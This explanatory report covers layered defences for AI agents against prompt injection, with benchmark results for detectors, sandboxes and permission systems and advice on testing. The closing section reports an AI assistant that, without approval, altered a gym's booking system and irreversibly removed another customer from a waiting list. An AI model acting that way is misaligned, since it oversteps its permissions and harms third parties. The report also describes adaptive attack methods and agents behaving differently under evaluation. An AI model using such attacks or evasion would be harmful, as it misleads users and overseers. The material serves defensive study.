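Google has described the layers of defence it has built around its Gemini agent. In its example, a user receives an electricity bill for $389 and asks Gemini to find out why it was so high. Gemini has to open the power company's website, read old bills in the user's email, and write scripts to compare them.

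| Layer | What it does in the example | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Runs the browser and the scripts in a microVM in Google's cloud | Hardware and virtualisation software |
| Content checks | Scan emails, web pages and files for injections, before and while Gemini reads them | Models |
| Rules for outgoing links | Limit which addresses Gemini can open or send information to | Fixed code |
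| Policy Guardian | Checks commands, scripts and file edits before they run | Fixed rules for routine commands, a model for the rest |
| Action Safety Agent | Checks changes on websites and in connected tools | A model, then the user if the stakes are high |
| Handover | Gives the browser to the user at the power company's sign-in page | The user |

Policy Guardian's model compares a risky command with the user's original request and the session so far. It can block the command, ask the user, or send feedback so that Gemini tries something safer. The Action Safety Agent makes a similar comparison just before Gemini changes anything outside the sandbox. It asks the user to confirm high-impact actions even on a site the user has set to "Always allow". Google wants Gemini to do routine research without interrupting the user, which should help reduce approval fatigue.

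All of this is Google's description of its own product. Its security teams' tests before launch included injections planted in documents, emails and web pages, but Google does not report success rates or how often the layers blocked a legitimate task. Outside results do not supply these figures. Nasr and colleagues' search attack beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every case, but that older model did not have these layers.

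### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures were independent, all three would miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In general, the probability that all three miss an attack is

P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁) · P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

where Mᵢ means that layer i misses it. The second factor is the chance that the second layer misses an attack that the first has already missed. This can be far above 10%, because whatever made the attack hard for one layer to recognise may make it hard for the next. If all we know is that each layer misses 10%, the combination could miss anything from none to 10%.

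For example, suppose 8% of attacks are fake bills in plain language, which all three layers always miss, and each layer independently misses 2% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 10% of all attacks. Multiplying the three miss rates gives about 0.1%, but together the layers miss 8%, which is 80 times as many. An attacker who discovers this will send only fake bills, and the three layers will miss all of them.

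Feedback can help an attacker even when the layers are independent. Suppose there are three layers, and each lets through one attempt in ten. If the attacker learns only whether the whole attack worked, success takes about 1,000 attempts on average. But if error messages reveal which layer blocked the attempt, and the attacker can fix one problem without causing another, success takes about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in all.

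Combining layers can still be worthwhile. In Deep and colleagues' tests, defences that each broke within 277 rounds on their own lasted all 500 rounds together. Nobody could have calculated this gain from the separate results.

### Which defences fail together

Two layers can back each other up only if both cover the same action. If Gemini were about to pay a fake bill on a website, the microVM would not stop the payment, and Policy Guardian deals with commands and files. That leaves the content checks and the Action Safety Agent, which both rely on models, and the user. The link rules would also help if Gemini were not allowed to open the site.

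Models may share weaknesses. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against each model, and some families of attack worked across many models and situations. Attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A small, cheap model checking a stronger one may therefore miss the attacks that get past the stronger one, though the contest did not test that arrangement.

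Some pairs of defences should fail for different reasons:

- A detector fails when an injection is worded harmlessly, while a limit on payees fails when the policy allows the wrong account. An attacker has to find wording and a goal that work together.
- Network limits and data labels can both stop private data from leaving. The first fail through a software flaw or a wrong setting, the second through a wrong label or a side channel.
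- A tired user may approve a payment of £900, but a fixed limit of £150 still blocks it.

Two detectors trained on similar attacks combine poorly, as do a detector and a behaviour monitor that both read the stranger's email. Human approval adds little to a monitor if the user sees only the agent's explanation of the payment. These judgements are based on how the defences work, because published tests mostly measure one defence at a time.

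### Ten defences against the same adaptive attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences that change the prompt, four filters, and four system-level defences that restrict what an agent can do: Progent, CaMeL, DRIFT and ROPE. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls in advance and has a model judge departures from the plan. ROPE allows a sensitive argument only if its value can be traced to the user.

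AutoDojo starts from known injections and improves them over six rounds. In each round, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the best five texts so far, proposes what kind of defence is active, and writes a new text. The software places the new text in content that agents read during several different user tasks, such as a hotel review. The only feedback Gemini receives is how many of those agents carried out the attacker's goal. It isn't told which defence is in place or what the users asked for, so the same text has to work across all the tasks.

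Even this limited attacker did much better than AgentDojo's fixed template against several defences on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Fixed attack, success | AutoDojo, success |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (system-level) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

AutoDojo succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% of the time against an agent with no defence. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models. When there was no attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI lowered the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most seven percentage points.

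With only six rounds, these rates are probably toward the low end of what an attacker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts per case and succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard, though on a different model. The good result for ROPE needs an independent check, because Ma and three of the other researchers also developed ROPE.

A defence that survives one adaptive attack may simply have faced a weak one. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same budget, and the best of them succeeded only 23.1% of the time against the undefended agent. The fixed template succeeded at least 43.3% of the time on every type of task. One of the four was AgentVigil, which PromptArmor's developers used to test their defence. The small budget may have been unfair to methods that need a longer search.

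### Vague requests

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the request left open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" is fully specified. "Pay the bill in this file" names the action, but the agent has to get the amount and the payee from the file. For "Do all the tasks on my to-do list", the agent has to read the list to find out which actions to take.

With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the action was left open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two types of task. Filters seemed to narrow this gap until the attacker adapted. AutoDojo then succeeded in 46 to 54% of the open-action cases against each of PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI. Against PIGuard, it succeeded in 54.2% of these cases but only 17.3% of fully specified tasks. When the agent is looking for something to do, an injection can be written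 as one more item on a to-do list, which leaves little for a filter that looks for commands to detect. Ma and colleagues tested the filters separately, so we don't know whether the same texts beat all three. But all three were weakest on the same type of task, so combining them would probably help less than their separate miss rates suggest.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% on every type of task, partly because Progent and DRIFT often allow only tools that read data when the request names no action. This restriction stops the attacker, but it would also stop the agent from doing the jobs on the user's list. The problem barely lowers AgentDojo's average utility, because only six of its 97 user tasks, by *AgentDyn*'s count, require the agent to change its plan along the way.

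### Progent and CaMeL on open-ended tasks

All 60 user tasks in *AgentDyn* require such a change of plan. They average about seven steps and give the agent about 33 tools, compared with half as many steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Each task also contains at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction fails.

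These are the results for GPT-4o under the fixed attack, except that MetaSecAlign is itself a model:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| MetaSecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
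| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models tested, because its program is fixed in advance. Progent did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25.0% of tasks, about half as many as the undefended agent. With so many tools, its policy writer had trouble granting the right permissions, and the mistakes built up over a long task until they blocked almost every useful tool.

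The benchmark puts CaMeL and Progent at a disadvantage because it includes only tasks that need replanning and instructs agents to finish without asking for confirmation. Both systems can refer difficult decisions to the user, so the results describe how they perform unattended. The security figures are also less impressive than they look. CaMeL's zero is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks, and MetaSecAlign's 9.0% comes from a fixed attack, whereas an adaptive attack had succeeded against it in 96% of AgentDojo cases.

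### What each kind of defence offers

| Defence | What it guarantees | If these assumptions hold | Cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Nothing, but attacks succeed less often | – | Little or no extra computation, some wrongful refusals | New kinds of wording, false information |
| Detectors | Nothing, but they stop many known attacks | – | A quarter to a half of tasks with PIGuard or ProtectAI, an extra model call per tool result with PromptArmor | Attacks that look like ordinary text |
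| Isolation and data labels | Untrusted text cannot cause actions or data flows that the policy forbids | Labels, policy and interpreter are correct | For CaMeL, 77% of tasks instead of 84%, nearly three times the tokens, and no open-ended tasks completed | False answers, side channels, anything the policy accepts |
| Sandbox | Code cannot reach files or networks outside its limits | The isolating software has no flaws and the settings are right | Start-up time, memory, work to set up | Misuse of permitted access |
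| Permission limits | No forbidden tool call takes effect | The monitor checks every call and the policy is right | For Progent, up to 7 points on AgentDojo, but most open-ended tasks | Harm done within the permissions |
| Human approval | Listed actions wait for the user's consent | Software enforces the wait | The user's time | Requests that the user approves without checking |
| Behaviour monitor | Nothing, but it catches some actions that fixed rules allow | – | For AttriGuard, 41 seconds per task instead of 14 | Harmful actions that seem to fit the task |

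How easily a developer can add a defence also matters. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL, unlike Progent's proxy, requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. They also find that systems of this general type are better at controlling actions than at preventing leaks, particularly leaks through side channels.

### How to test a defence

A company testing whether its bill-paying assistant is safe to release should assume that the attacker knows the defence, including the payment policy. It should also state how many attempts the attacker gets and what feedback follows each one. A second test with AutoDojo's attacker, which doesn't know the defence, is useful because it is closer to what most criminals could do. Success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts are more informative than a single rate.

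CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much a measured attack success rate depends on whether the attacks suit the model being tested. In experiments published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and tried them on others they had set aside, because an attack tuned to one task may fail on another. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

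No single method of attack is enough. The testers should include fixed attacks, an automated search and skilled people, since each sometimes succeeds where the others fail. Narisetty and colleagues propose further attacks for defences that restrict actions:

- Disguise the source of a piece of data, so that the software gives it the wrong label.
- Persuade the user to approve a harmful request.
- Extract information through side channels.
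- Achieve the attacker's goal using only actions the policy allows.

They have not yet run the last of these against Progent. It is probably the most important test for the bill-paying assistant, because paying a fake bill is the kind of action the assistant is meant to perform.

Tests need repeated runs because the same agent can respond differently to the same email. When CAISI tried each of five attacker goals 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Reports should give the success rate for each goal, because a 10% chance of the ransom attack is worse than a 90% chance of the harmless email.

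If no attack succeeds in n independent test cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeated trials of the same case do not count as independent cases. A company would therefore need about 300 separate cases without a successful attack to claim a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim one below 0.1%.

Testers should measure utility both with and without attacks. In the GPT-4o results, PromptGuard looks harmless without attacks, but under attack it discards whole tool results and the share of completed tasks falls from 60.0% to 20.8%. Testers should also record the time and tokens each task takes and how often the agent asks the user for approval.

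Testers should also attack the agent with no defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Ma and colleagues' fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without one, so almost any defence would have looked excellent. For a layered system, testers can let every layer judge every attack, even after another layer has blocked it. This measures how many attacks get past every layer, without assuming that the layers fail independently. An attacker should then optimise against the whole system, since attacks built to beat one layer are weak evidence of what could beat them all.

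### Official advice

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Read strictly, this advice rules out an assistant with access to a company's bank account. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to an agent for repetitive work. For example, a company could pay its electricity bill by direct debit.

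In one of the agencies' examples, a purchasing agent has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only when installing it. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. The agencies recommend least privilege and several layers of defence. They also warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation, which is a reason to keep monitoring an agent that has passed its tests.

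Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a model. He likes a rule of thumb from an online discussion that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then pay anyone. He also advises logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal them. He warns buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and says a language model may be the wrong choice if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

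The NCSC followed this with interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models acted without permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice calls for sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

Even a low-risk task can go wrong without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. Without approval, it changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. If the gym's software had let the assistant change only its own user's bookings, the other customer would have kept their place.
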